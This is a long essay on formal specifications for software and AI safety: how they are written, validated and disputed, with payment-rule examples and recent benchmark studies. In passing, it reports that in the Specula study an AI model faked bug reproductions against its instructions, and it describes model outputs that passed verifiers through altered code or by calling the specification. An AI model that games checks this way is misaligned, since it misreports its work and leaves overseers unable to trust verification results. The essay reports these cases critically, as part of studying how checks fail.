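It is much harder to specify what a molecule must not do in a human body. Atlas Computing proposed to start with quantities that laboratories can measure. A specification would consist of a list of biological activities, such as how strongly a molecule binds to a certain receptor, with limits for each:

```
∀ activities k on the list:  activity(molecule, k) ≤ limit(k)
```

To check a new molecule before anyone makes it, a program has to predict these values. Atlas therefore wanted to organise a toxicity forecasting contest modelled on CASP, in which teams predict protein shapes before the organisers reveal the laboratory results. Such a contest would provide a reliable estimate of the prediction error, which the ε + δ bound requires.

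The contest does not appear to have taken place, and Atlas has since turned to founding new organisations. The idea is still reasonable, but even perfect forecasts would cover only the activities on the list. Thalidomide, a sedative from the 1950s, seemed very safe in the tests of the time and would have met a specification based on them, but those tests did not examine its effect on unborn children.

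Viruses are the subject of a more detailed dispute. In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body at the level of molecules. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that such a simulation would be needed to predict how often an infected person will cough, but not to show that a virus can't infect people. For that, one could compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

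This is a clever simplification, but it needs extremely accurate predictions. Suppose a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 on their surface, which makes 90,000 pairs. If the program wrongly flags one harmless pair in 1,000, it will raise about 90 false alarms for every harmless virus. Even if it wrongly flags only one in 100,000, it will reject about 59% of harmless viruses, assuming the errors are independent. Making the program less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but make it more likely to miss the one harmful pair. Ammann acknowledges in a reply that the wider plan, which includes a stock of antibodies against possible threats, is beyond current capabilities.

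Omohundro's DNA machine needs no such predictions, because engineers would only have to prove that its software keeps to the approved list.

### Which of Dickson's objections succeed?

Dickson mainly objects that there are no complete rules for the physical world from which to prove anything, so a proof can only be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". Ammann agrees that every model is imperfect, but replies that a guarantee needs a model whose claims are true, not one that describes everything. A grid controller doesn't need the position of every electron if it has a reliable limit for each line.

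This reply is convincing for narrow uses if people know which factors matter. The wet road is a familiar engineering problem that a wider margin solves, though it could be fatal if the designer had never thought of rain. In an open environment, nobody can list all the factors, so nobody can show that the model covers them. Dickson's objection therefore succeeds against a claim such as "this drone will never harm anyone", which Ammann doesn't defend.

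His second objection is that even perfect rules are of little use without detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Ammann again proposes using ranges, so that the proof covers every starting point that fits the measurements. This works if small differences stay small. If an error doubles at every step, a 1% error exceeds 100% after seven steps, and the range soon includes almost every possible outcome. Poor data therefore complicate guarantees about a grid where small errors stay small, but they rule out most long-range guarantees about weather, epidemics or markets.

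Dickson also expects guarantees to last only for short periods. Errors do accumulate, but the car example shows why a short guarantee is often enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests deploying a system for a fixed period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes a new check. This doesn't work for actions that nobody can reverse. Once someone releases a modified virus, no backup controller can take it back, so the guarantee has to cover everything that happens afterwards.

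He is also right that successes with software are weak evidence about physical systems. His example is the Perseverance rover, where the guarantee covered the landing software but not the landing. The same applies to the HACMS helicopter. Software proofs are still useful for physical systems, because removing one cause of failure helps even if others remain. But nobody should call a vehicle "safe" just because its software has been verified.

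People also need to know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device. These can detect a swapped program but not a worn brake or a defective transistor, because such faults have no digital signature. Inspections and monitors still have to find them.

Finally, Dickson doubts that AI will help in time, because it is better at proving theorems than at the earlier work of modelling and specification. Ammann expects AI systems to help with that work too, by suggesting parts of a model and looking for cases its human designers would not expect, while people make the final decisions about what it contains. Since then, AI systems have become far better at proofs, but the grid and supply-chain projects have not yet shown a comparable advance in world models. Part of the reason may be that a proof can be checked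 within seconds, while checking a model of a physical system requires waiting for measurements.

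## Who writes the specifications, and can AI help?

Few people can write a formal specification. An accountant knows that the company must not pay a supplier twice but probably can't read Lean or Cedar. A Lean specialist could write the rule but may not know that the company pays some invoices in instalments.

Even small specifications take experts a long time. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote Rocq specifications for 164 short programming exercises. This took several person-weeks, although the writers had years of experience with proof assistants. If "several" means four, that is about an hour per exercise. Specifications for larger systems can take months. Most existing software has no formal specification, so AI models have few examples to learn from.

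### From a vague rule to a formal one

Suppose a company wants its payment software to follow the rule "a payment must not be made twice". As a failure specification:

```
∀ payments p, q:  p ≠ q → ¬ same(p, q)
```

Everything in this formula is precise except "same", which could mean the same request, the same invoice, or the same payee and amount. An accountant may find it hard to choose between these in the abstract, but can easily say what should happen in particular cases:

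| Second payment | Same request | Same invoice | Same payee and amount | Accountant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a network fault, the software resends a request to pay an invoice in full | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Two clerks each enter invoice 118, for £1,000 | Allow | Block | Block | Block |
| The company has paid £600 of an invoice and now pays the other £400 | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |
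| April's rent invoice is for the same amount as March's | Allow | Allow | Block | Allow |

Each definition gets one case wrong. A limit on the total paid for each invoice gets all four right:

```
∀ invoices i:  total_paid(i) ≤ amount_due(i)
```

But now suppose the company pays the first £500 of a £1,000 invoice, and a network fault makes the software send the request again. The total is £1,000, so the new rule allows the second payment. The specification therefore also needs the clause about requests:

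```
∀ payments p, q:  p ≠ q → request(p) ≠ request(q)
```

This still doesn't stop two clerks from each entering the same first instalment, because their requests are different. To prevent that, the company would have to number its instalments. The accountant must also decide whether a payment the bank returned counts towards the total. These are questions about how the company works, and knowing a formal language doesn't help answer them.

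### How a program can find the right questions

A program can look for such cases by comparing several drafts of the same rule. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times. For every pair of drafts, A and B, a solver then looked for a situation that one allows and the other forbids:

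```
A ∧ ¬B    or    B ∧ ¬A
```

Any case the solver finds where two drafts differ is a concrete one for someone to decide, as when AWS's tools compare two versions of a Cedar rule set. For the payment rule, a solver could find the case of the two clerks, because a draft that says "same request" allows their second payment and one that says "same invoice" blocks it. In one of Hall and Eiers's examples, the drafts differed on whether a temperature range for the dialysis fluid included its limits, and the solver returned exactly 33°C and 40°C, the two limits.

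Twelve of the 64 requirements produced conflicting drafts. The language model then reworded these requirements until all five drafts agreed, and the user could edit the final wording. However, agreement shows only that the model interprets the new wording consistently. That interpretation may still be wrong, and a user who skims the wording could miss the error. If all five drafts share a misreading from the start, they don't conflict, so the model doesn't reword the requirement.

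TiCoder, a system described in *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), generates several programs from a user's request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular result is right. For example, removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but answering a yes-or-no question about an example is clearly easier than reviewing a formula.

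Another option is to translate the drafts back into English, as *ClarifySTL* (2026) does for requirements about timing. A language model compares the translations with the original requirement and asks the user about the ambiguous part. This suits people who can't read the formulas, though the translation can introduce mistakes.

### Where the first draft comes from

A plain-language description is the most direct source for a specification. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model split the description into small requirements and write tests for each. For example, "Find the most frequent element" needs a rule for ties, which the list [1, 2] tests because both numbers occur once. If the draft specification fails this test, the failure can be traced to that requirement, and the model can repair the relevant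 clause without rewriting the rest. With Claude Opus 4.5, the method reached 86.6% on Verina, a benchmark of specification tasks in Lean. It needs a working program to label the correct outputs for the tests, which a new project may not have.

Existing code contains many details that nobody wrote down elsewhere, but it also contains bugs. If the payment software lets two clerks pay the same invoice, a specification that describes the software faithfully will allow it too.

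Tests record what developers wanted in particular cases. It was easy for Anthropic and Theorem to turn fuzz tests into specifications because "exits normally" means the same thing for every input. A test that checks that one repeated payment is blocked is harder to generalise, because it doesn't show whether the payment was wrong because it repeated the request, the invoice or the amount.

Published standards are often the best source for specifications because experts have already argued over the details, but the standards still need to be translated into a formal language. Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography* that cryptographic standards typically use semi-formal English and pseudocode, which often don't suit proofs. Microsoft has translated two standards, SHA-3 and the post-quantum standard ML-KEM, and is releasing the specifications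 with verified code, according to its *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*. But published standards don't specify how a particular company handles instalments.

### Specula: from code to specifications

*Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) uses AI agents to write specifications for existing systems in which many computers or threads work at once. Bugs in these systems may appear only when events happen in a rare order, so ordinary tests often miss them. The agents use TLA+, a language for describing such systems, to write a simplified model of what the code does and invariants that must hold in every state the model can reach. Almost all the invariants are failure specifications.

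Specula works in five steps:

1. Agents read the code, comments, documentation, tests and bug reports, and propose invariants. They have to cite evidence for each one, such as a bug report or an earlier change to the code.
2. They write a model of the parts of the code that matter to the invariants.
3. They run the real program, record what it does, and check that the model can reproduce the recording. If it can't, they repair the model.
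4. A model checker searches the model for a state that breaks an invariant.
5. The agents try to cause the same violation in the real program. If they fail, they look for a mistake in the model or the invariant.

An agent could pass the third step by making the model too permissive. For example, a model that lets servers vote for any candidate can reproduce every recorded election. The fourth step helps prevent this because such a model also reaches states that break the invariants.

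Choosing the invariants takes judgement. In databases that keep copies on several servers, a textbook rule is that a committed entry must be in permanent storage on most of the servers. MongoDB can instead report an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory, which is faster. Specula found in the project's history that this was deliberate, so it used a weaker invariant. That is the right choice for checking whether MongoDB works as its developers intended. But a customer whose data must survive a power cut might still want the stronger rule, and the code could not show that.

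Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One was a deadlock in a GCC library for parallel programs that had gone unnoticed for at least five years. Checking a system typically took under four hours and cost $57 in model use. In a comparison on five systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same language model with standard TLA+ tools found three.

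The agents had to fix errors in the first drafts of the model for all 48 systems and of the invariants for 36. They fixed 91% of these errors in one round. Of the violations that reached the fifth step, 47.5% were real bugs, and 48.8% led to a correction of the model or an invariant. One wrong invariant, that the two gateways of a network link are never both on standby, took four revisions because each search found another legitimate exception.

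Cheng and colleagues report no false positives, because the agents reproduced the violations in real code. But a reproduced violation is a bug only if the invariant is correct, so the developers' confirmations are stronger evidence. The results also depend on a capable model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Opus 4.8, Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs. In six cases, Sonnet violated its instructions by faking a reproduction, putting the running system directly into a forbidden state.

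AI-written specifications can contain errors and still be useful for finding bugs. A missing invariant may cause Specula to overlook a bug, and a wrong one mostly wastes computing time. But if a specification is used to decide which outputs to accept, a missing clause lets faulty outputs through.

### Accepted by the tool, or right?

When an AI writes both a program and its specification, a verifier's acceptance is little evidence that the specification is right. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, measured the difference on 762 tasks for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. They used five language models, including older ones such as GPT-4o, to produce 13,716 files, each with a program, a specification and a proof:

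- Verus accepted 52% of the files.
- Among the accepted files it could score, it proved 46.8% of the specifications equivalent to the reference specification for the task.
- So only about 24% of all files were both accepted and provably equivalent.

One task was to return the shortest list in a collection. The AI-written specification required the output to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

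Some of the other accepted specifications may be correct, since a proof of equivalence can fail only because it is difficult. About 24% of the accepted files had more definite evidence of a fault, usually a concrete case where the specification was wrong. The status of roughly another 30% is uncertain.

Acceptance can also be a poor guide to which method is better. With the model Qwen3-Coder, one method got 20.6 percentage points more tasks accepted than another, but their equivalence rates differed by at most half a point. In a separate experiment, *Spec-Harness* (2026) found that 25.7% of 14,934 accepted specifications either had no postcondition or came with code that the model had changed.

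Newer models have the same problem. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, tested four of them on Verina's 189 tasks. A draft counted as right if the benchmark could confirm that it was neither too strict nor too loose. They also tested whether it helps to ask questions first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put up to three or ten questions to a simulated developer, then wrote a clearer description for the model that produced the Lean:

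| Model writing the Lean | Valid Lean, no questions | Right, no questions | Right, up to 3 questions | Right, up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

Asking questions seems to have helped GPT-5.6 and Gemini, but none of the changes is statistically clear. Where results got worse, the losses were mostly in postconditions, which suggests that the models failed to translate the answers into Lean. The simulated developer was another copy of Sonnet that could see the correct specification, so it was probably more precise than a person would be. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well such questions work with people.

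Scores vary a lot between benchmarks. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written specifications for 581 problems from a programming competition, using the competition's own test cases, including ones competitors designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems and other leading models on 51–58%. Models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could solve in code.

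Yang and colleagues report a best score of only 28%, but this score partly measures how well the models write proofs. Their method also requires a language model to prove that the specification accepts each correct example, and the best model could do this for every example in only 30% of tasks, even when experts had written the specifications.

The reference specifications can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues, who took theirs from existing benchmarks, picked out 61 of the 762 for closer review and found likely defects in 36. After they restored a missing guarantee in one reference, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the corrected version.

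### Tools that keep a person in charge

Several organisations are trying to combine AI drafts with human decisions, but much of this work is still planned. Atlas Computing has funding for a prototype that helps people generate and validate specifications. In March 2025, Evan Miyazono wrote that the prototype would start with plain-language descriptions of cryptography and might later cover other kinds of policy. Atlas hired Jason Gross for the ten months of the grant. The funder's project page, Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*, still describes the tool as something Atlas "will design and develop". Atlas now concentrates on founding new organisations, so it is unclear how far the tool will be developed.

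Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* proposes an assistant that lets a designer choose between alternatives. The designer would supply documents, code or an unfinished specification. A generative model would write several candidates, and a separate program would check them, for example for contradictions. The designer would then see a few meaningful options or questions in plain language, never the model's raw output. For the payment rule, one question might be whether a second instalment should go through. Galois calls the design a "notional architecture" and planned to start with prototypes for its own projects.

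*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025), from NASA's Ames Research Center, outlines a similar tool called REACT. An engineer would accept or reject concrete scenarios until only one reading of a requirement was left. REACT would then pass that reading to FRET, an existing tool that translates restricted English into logic. Cryspen's *Spectrum* describes an EU-funded set of tools for developers who use AI coding agents. The company is still building the tools and testing them with customers.

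Some parts already work. Specula is open source, and several companies have used it. The coding tool Kiro lets people write a specification in Lean, or describe what they want and have an AI formalise it. Someone then reviews the specification or tries it on examples before the AI writes any code. AI Engineer's account of a 2026 talk quotes the speaker, Pant, as saying that "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof."

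### Who owns a specification?

Owning a specification means more than approving the first version. Galois points out that requirements, software and verification tools all change, and the specification has to change with them. Suppose the bank returns a £1,000 payment because the supplier has closed its account, and the payment rule then blocks the second attempt. The company could record the correction like this:

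```
Rule:         total paid on an invoice ≤ amount due
Version 3:    payments that the bank has returned no longer count
Reason:       the rule blocked a legitimate second attempt
Changed case: £1,000 paid, returned, paid again
              (version 2: block; version 3: allow)
Approved by:  head of accounts (meaning), engineer (formula)
```

A solver can often find the changed case, and the head of accounts can then approve the change without reading the formula. The company should also rerun its old cases on every new version. If version 3 let two clerks pay invoice 118, someone would notice before that version took effect.

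Each clause should also be traceable to its source. Specula's agents cite evidence for every invariant, and Ye and colleagues link each test to a requirement. REACT would do the same for aircraft software, to help engineers comply with the industry standard DO-178C. If the company later pays an invoice twice, such records can show whether the accountant gave the wrong rule, the engineer or AI mistranslated it, or the company changed how it works and nobody updated the specification.

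If the head of accounts reads only the English and the engineer reads only the formula, the record can show two approvals even though nobody has compared the two versions. They can reduce the risk of a mismatch by agreeing on the same concrete cases. One person should still be responsible for the whole rule, including the cases that neither of them thought of. An AI that drafted the formula can't take on that responsibility, and the company will usually bear the loss if the formula is wrong, whoever wrote it.

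People whose work is checked against a specification should be able to challenge it but not change it alone. A clerk whose payment is blocked has a reason to loosen the rule, and may be right that it is too strict, but someone else should decide whether to change it. The same applies to an AI agent whose outputs have to pass the check, so it shouldn't have permission to edit the specification file.

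## How can people tell whether a specification says what they meant?

An accountant and an engineer can agree on every clause of a payment rule and still get the rule wrong. The checker will enforce it exactly as written, and the company will trust the results more than it would trust an unchecked program. This misplaced trust is the most serious objection to relying on formal specifications. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis, calls the problem false assurance and says it can undermine months or years of verification work.

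No proof can fully establish that a specification matches what people mean. The proof would need a formal statement of what they mean, and that would be another specification. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right.

People can test whether a specification matches what they intended, which is called specification validation. This is separate from checking whether an output meets the specification. A specification is too loose if it accepts outputs that people would reject, and too strict if it rejects outputs they would accept. Users usually notice when it is too strict, because good outputs keep failing. A loose specification makes proofs easier to find, so nothing draws attention to the mistake.

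### What "verified" can mean

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a claim such as "99% of the programs were verified" mixes up three questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture the requirement?

Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. Here are two versions, slightly adapted, in which r is the program's output:

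```
Version 1
  specification:   MaxCorrect(L, r) means:  r ∈ L  and  ∀ x ∈ L: x ≤ r
  program:         max(L): return 0
  postcondition:   none

Version 2
  specification:   MaxCorrect(L, r) means:  r ≥ 0
  program:         max(L): return 0
  postcondition:   MaxCorrect(L, r)
```

The verifier Dafny would accept both versions. In version 1, the specification is right, but the program has no postcondition, so Dafny never compares the two. In version 2, the postcondition refers to the specification, but the specification is far too loose. Given [5, 3, 7], the program returns 0, which meets the specification because 0 ≥ 0. The specification is also too strict, since it rejects the right answer for [−5, −2]. Both programs have a vacuous proof, which is a valid proof of a statement too weak to constrain the output.

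Vempaty and colleagues wrote a small program to check whether a proof refers to the specification. It looks for at least one postcondition that names something the specification defines, and it runs in less than a hundredth of a second. They wrote it after an audit of their own system, VCG, in which about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed this test.

They then applied the test to an earlier method by Li and colleagues, which has a language model write a program in Dafny and then translates it into Python. They ran the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each:

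| Result on HumanEval | Share |
|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% of attempts |
| The program had any postcondition | 5.3% of accepted programs |
| A postcondition referred to the specification | 1.9% of accepted programs |

On two harder benchmarks, the last figure was 2.7% and 2.3%.

The instructions partly explain the gap. The prompt didn't ask for postconditions, and its worked example had a list of expected results instead, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern. The test can also reject a meaningful postcondition, such as r = 2 × x, if it is written out in full instead of naming a separate definition. But at least 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so at most 5.3% could have had a meaningful one.

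Dafny's 99.1% acceptance rate was almost no evidence that the code was correct. The result doesn't show that the model wrote bad code or couldn't write specifications, though. The programs were mostly fine, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's ordinary tests.

VCG now rejects any component whose proof doesn't refer to the specification. Vempaty and colleagues used it to write Rust programs for two other benchmarks, then ran tests that the system had not seen:

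| Benchmark | Fully verified programs | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust, 208 short exercises | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, 687 problems from LeetCode | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

A faulty specification could explain these failures, but so could an error in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures had each cause.

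They also examined the specifications of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of those specifications, or 40.7%, passed the benchmark's own checks. Some of the failures may be harmless, because one check requires the precondition to be equivalent to the benchmark's. But even when the program is good, a faulty specification can cause trouble later, when someone asks an AI for a faster program that meets the same specification.

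### Trying good and bad outputs

A simple way to validate a specification is to try it on outputs that people have already judged. For the list [5, 3, 7], only 7 is right:

| Postcondition | 7 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r ≥ 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| r is in the list | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| No number in the list is larger than r | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
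| r is in the list, and no number in it is larger | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Someone who tries only 7 and 0 will conclude that the last three postconditions are all correct. Two of them are faulty, but only trying 5 exposes one and only trying 8 exposes the other. The wrong outputs should therefore resemble mistakes that programs actually make. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose wrong outputs, such as results that are off by one.

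In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested postconditions for 1,006 programming competition problems against right and wrong outputs. Their tool, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into an ordinary program that can run on particular outputs. They got wrong outputs by running faulty versions of each correct program and by altering correct outputs. A typical problem has about 270 right outputs and 2,600 wrong ones. Experts had already reviewed the specifications, but the tool still found 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong output. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 twice if the number isn't there. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8.

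Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, test preconditions too. One task in their benchmark is to remove the number at position k from a list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the right output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. Each of the wrong outputs breaks a different clause of the postcondition:

```
[1, 2, 4]       the list has the wrong length
[2, 2, 4, 5]    a number before position k has changed
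[1, 2, 4, 4]    a number after position k is wrong
```

The right precondition for this list is k < 5. Requiring k < 4 makes the specification looser, even though the condition itself is stricter, because the program may then do anything when k is 4. Requiring only k < 6 makes the specification impossible to meet, because there is nothing to remove when k is 5.

Verina has a trusted reference specification for each task, so its evaluator can sometimes prove that a draft is right. Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, and Q′ the draft postcondition:

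```
not too loose:    ∀ x, y:  P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) → Q(x, y)
not too strict:   ∀ x, y:  P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) → Q′(x, y)
```

If the evaluator can't find a proof, it relies on the tests, and a pass then means only that the property might hold. Ye and colleagues call the first property soundness and the second completeness, while Xie and colleagues swap the terms. This method works well for grading language models, but a company writing a new payment rule has no reference to compare it with.

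Without a reference, somebody has to decide which outputs are right. If an AI misreads the requirement and then writes both the specification and the tests, the specification will pass the tests even though both are wrong. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out that it is also hard to generate wrong outputs when several outputs are right. Suppose a function has to return a position of the largest number in [7, 3, 7]. Positions 0 and 2 are both right, so a test that changes 0 to 2 and requires the specification to reject the result will fail a correct specification.

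Tests can also miss rare gaps. If a postcondition accepts one in 10,000 of the wrong outputs a generator produces, 2,600 random tests have only a 23% chance of exposing the gap.

Some postconditions can't run, for example because they make a claim about infinitely many numbers. Post2Exe can convert 85% of those in VeriContest. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had the same difficulty when they rewrote the benchmark's specifications so that AI agents could prove the programs correct in Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, for $1,792, but the tests could validate only 658 of the 1,007 rewritten specifications. An AI agent reviewed the rest, partly by sampling. The review found no mistakes, but it compared the new specifications with the old ones, so it would have missed an old one that misstated the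 problem.

### Planting bugs in the program

People can also test a specification by deliberately adding a bug to the program. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification doesn't rule out that bug. CertiK's *The Move Prover* describes a case in which the company's engineers added a bug to a function that a verifier had accepted. The verifier accepted the faulty version too, because the specification contained a mistake.

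Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list by keeping each number greater than the best so far. If someone changes "greater" to "less", the program returns the smallest number. A specification that requires only that the result be in the list will accept the changed program, which shows that a clause is missing.

Tools can introduce bugs into programs automatically. To produce wrong outputs for their benchmark, Yang and colleagues swapped plus with minus and "and" with "or", then asked a language model for subtler bugs where necessary. A common score for a specification is the share of faulty programs that it rejects.

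This score can be too low, because an altered program may still be correct, and a good specification should accept it. For example, changing "greater" to "greater or equal" doesn't change which number is largest. The score can also be too high, because a verifier may reject a program for reasons unrelated to the specification. *Spec-Harness* gives scores for three specifications of a function that switches a letter between upper and lower case. An exact specification scored 0.94, and an AI-written one with gaps scored 0.36. An empty specification, which allows any output, scored 0.09 instead of 0 because the verifier failed to prove an unrelated range check in one altered program. The three scores are in the right order, but they don't show which clause to repair.

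Planted bugs also cover only the kinds of mistake that a tool can insert. For example, swapping plus and minus signs will never produce a program that sorts a list correctly but also copies it to a stranger's server.

### Proving what should follow

Another method is to write down facts that should follow from the specification and try to prove them, as Loeffler and Stoll did with their definition of the zeta function. If a task has only one right output for each input, one such fact is that the specification allows only one:

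```
∀ L, r, s:  Post(L, r) ∧ Post(L, s) → r = s
```

For [5, 3, 7], the postcondition r ≥ 0 fails this test because it allows both 0 and 7. "No number in the list is larger than r" also fails because it allows 7 and 8. The full postcondition passes because any two results r and s that satisfy it must be equal. Both are in the list, and no number in the list is larger than either of them, so r ≤ s and s ≤ r.

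The proof covers every list and doesn't require anyone to invent wrong outputs. However, the postcondition r = 0 would also pass, since it allows only one output. To rule this out, people need at least one known result, such as 7 for [5, 3, 7]. If the specification accepts that result, the proof of uniqueness shows that it rejects every other output for that list. In related work, Vempaty and colleagues are trying to turn the examples in a problem's description into facts that the specification must satisfy.

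People should also check that the assumptions can be true. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which an AI formalised a statement beginning "if 3ˣ = 5" and made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies this equation, so the false conclusion could be proved from it. Asking for one example that meets the assumptions would have exposed the mistake.

This method finds only faults that contradict a fact somebody thought to write down. An accountant who forgets about returned payments when writing the rule will probably forget them when listing its consequences.

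### Comparing independent drafts

Comparing several AI-written drafts of a specification, as Hall and Eiers did for the dialysis machine, is a good way to find unclear requirements. Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence that they are right, because a model often repeats the same mistake in several drafts.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the most common draft specification is wrong. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Of the 30 drafts a model wrote, only five were right, and eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists.

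Dai and colleagues try to break this pattern by making the model write each specification in two artificial languages. A program builds the languages from pieces of earlier drafts, so that the same specification has a different structure in each. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. These are the results on two benchmarks, averaged over three model settings:

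| Share of tasks | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At least one early draft was right | 39% | 13% |
| Choosing the most common draft gave an accepted specification | 73% | 49% |
| The two-language method gave an accepted specification | 30% | 9% |

Choosing the most common draft must often have produced a wrong specification, since many of those tasks had no correct draft. The two-language method was more cautious, but only 38% to 76% of the specifications it accepted passed the tests, depending on the model and the benchmark. The models were small, and stronger ones would probably do better.

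Disagreement between drafts was more informative. One task is to check whether any rotation of one word occurs inside another, but its description doesn't cover the case where a word is empty. All ten valid drafts in one language gave "true" for this case, while eight of ten in the other gave "false". The drafts within each language mostly agreed, so neither set alone would have raised much doubt. Comparing the two sets exposed the gap in the description, but only the user can decide what the result should be when a word is empty.

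Two drafts may be less independent than they seem. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model turn the entry criteria for clinical trials into a specification and another write a program for the same criteria, then used Dafny to compare them. In a first version, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and the program passed at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When each model read the original text itself, the agreement rate was only 59%, even though the same model played both roles. Part of this drop comes from the instructions, since one prompt asked for a literal reading and the other for the clinical intent. But the high agreement in the first version was not evidence that the extracted facts were right, because both models had relied on the same list.

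With a weaker model in the second role, Maji also found a program that passed Dafny's check because it called the specification to get its answer. The program contained no independent reading of the criteria.

### An objection from 1979

Long before AI wrote code, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail. In its account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it in their own words, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. A written proof alone isn't enough. It argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for this process, so people can only believe them blindly or not at all.

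They also made two objections about specifications. The first is that a requirement starts out informal, so the step from it to a formal specification has to be informal too. The second is that a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. But in real projects, developers change the program after looking at the specification, and change the specification when the program fails.

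Some of their predictions were wrong. They expected that no automatic verifier would ever approve a real-life program, but *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses* (Recto, 2020) cites seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert as evidence that they were too pessimistic. They also thought that a verification would be worthless unless people could read it, but in November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on the checkers and a trusted statement to certify Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has read in full.

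They also argued that programs change constantly and each change could require a new proof. Donaldson thinks this argument is much weaker if AI can repair proofs automatically, and there is growing evidence that it can. But he adds that AI-written proofs make it more important to review and test specifications.

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, agree that proofs and programs develop through a social process but see no conflict between that process and formal verification. This seems right, provided that people examine the specification. Mathlib's definitions get this scrutiny because many mathematicians build on them and are likely to notice if one behaves strangely. A company's payment rule may have only two readers, and nobody outside the company will use it. De Millo and colleagues' argument is therefore still strong for private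 specifications.

Outside readers can find mistakes even in specifications written by experts. Symbolic Software (2026) reports two bugs in the mathematical specification of the ML-KEM standard that Cryspen used for its verified cryptography library. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, so its account is not neutral. Outsiders could look for such bugs only because Cryspen had published its work.

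De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system can't fail remove the safeguards that would limit the damage. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, who had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified. A hospital with a proof that its access rules meet the specification should still log who opens each record, because the log could reveal a case that the specification missed.

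### Is a specification easier to read than the output?

The case for specifications assumes that people can judge them more easily than the outputs. Sorting fits this assumption, since two short clauses cover every sorting program, however complicated. But some specifications are much longer. In Verina, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program has 9. The longest specification, however, has 62 lines, while the longest program has 38. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that specifications of real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

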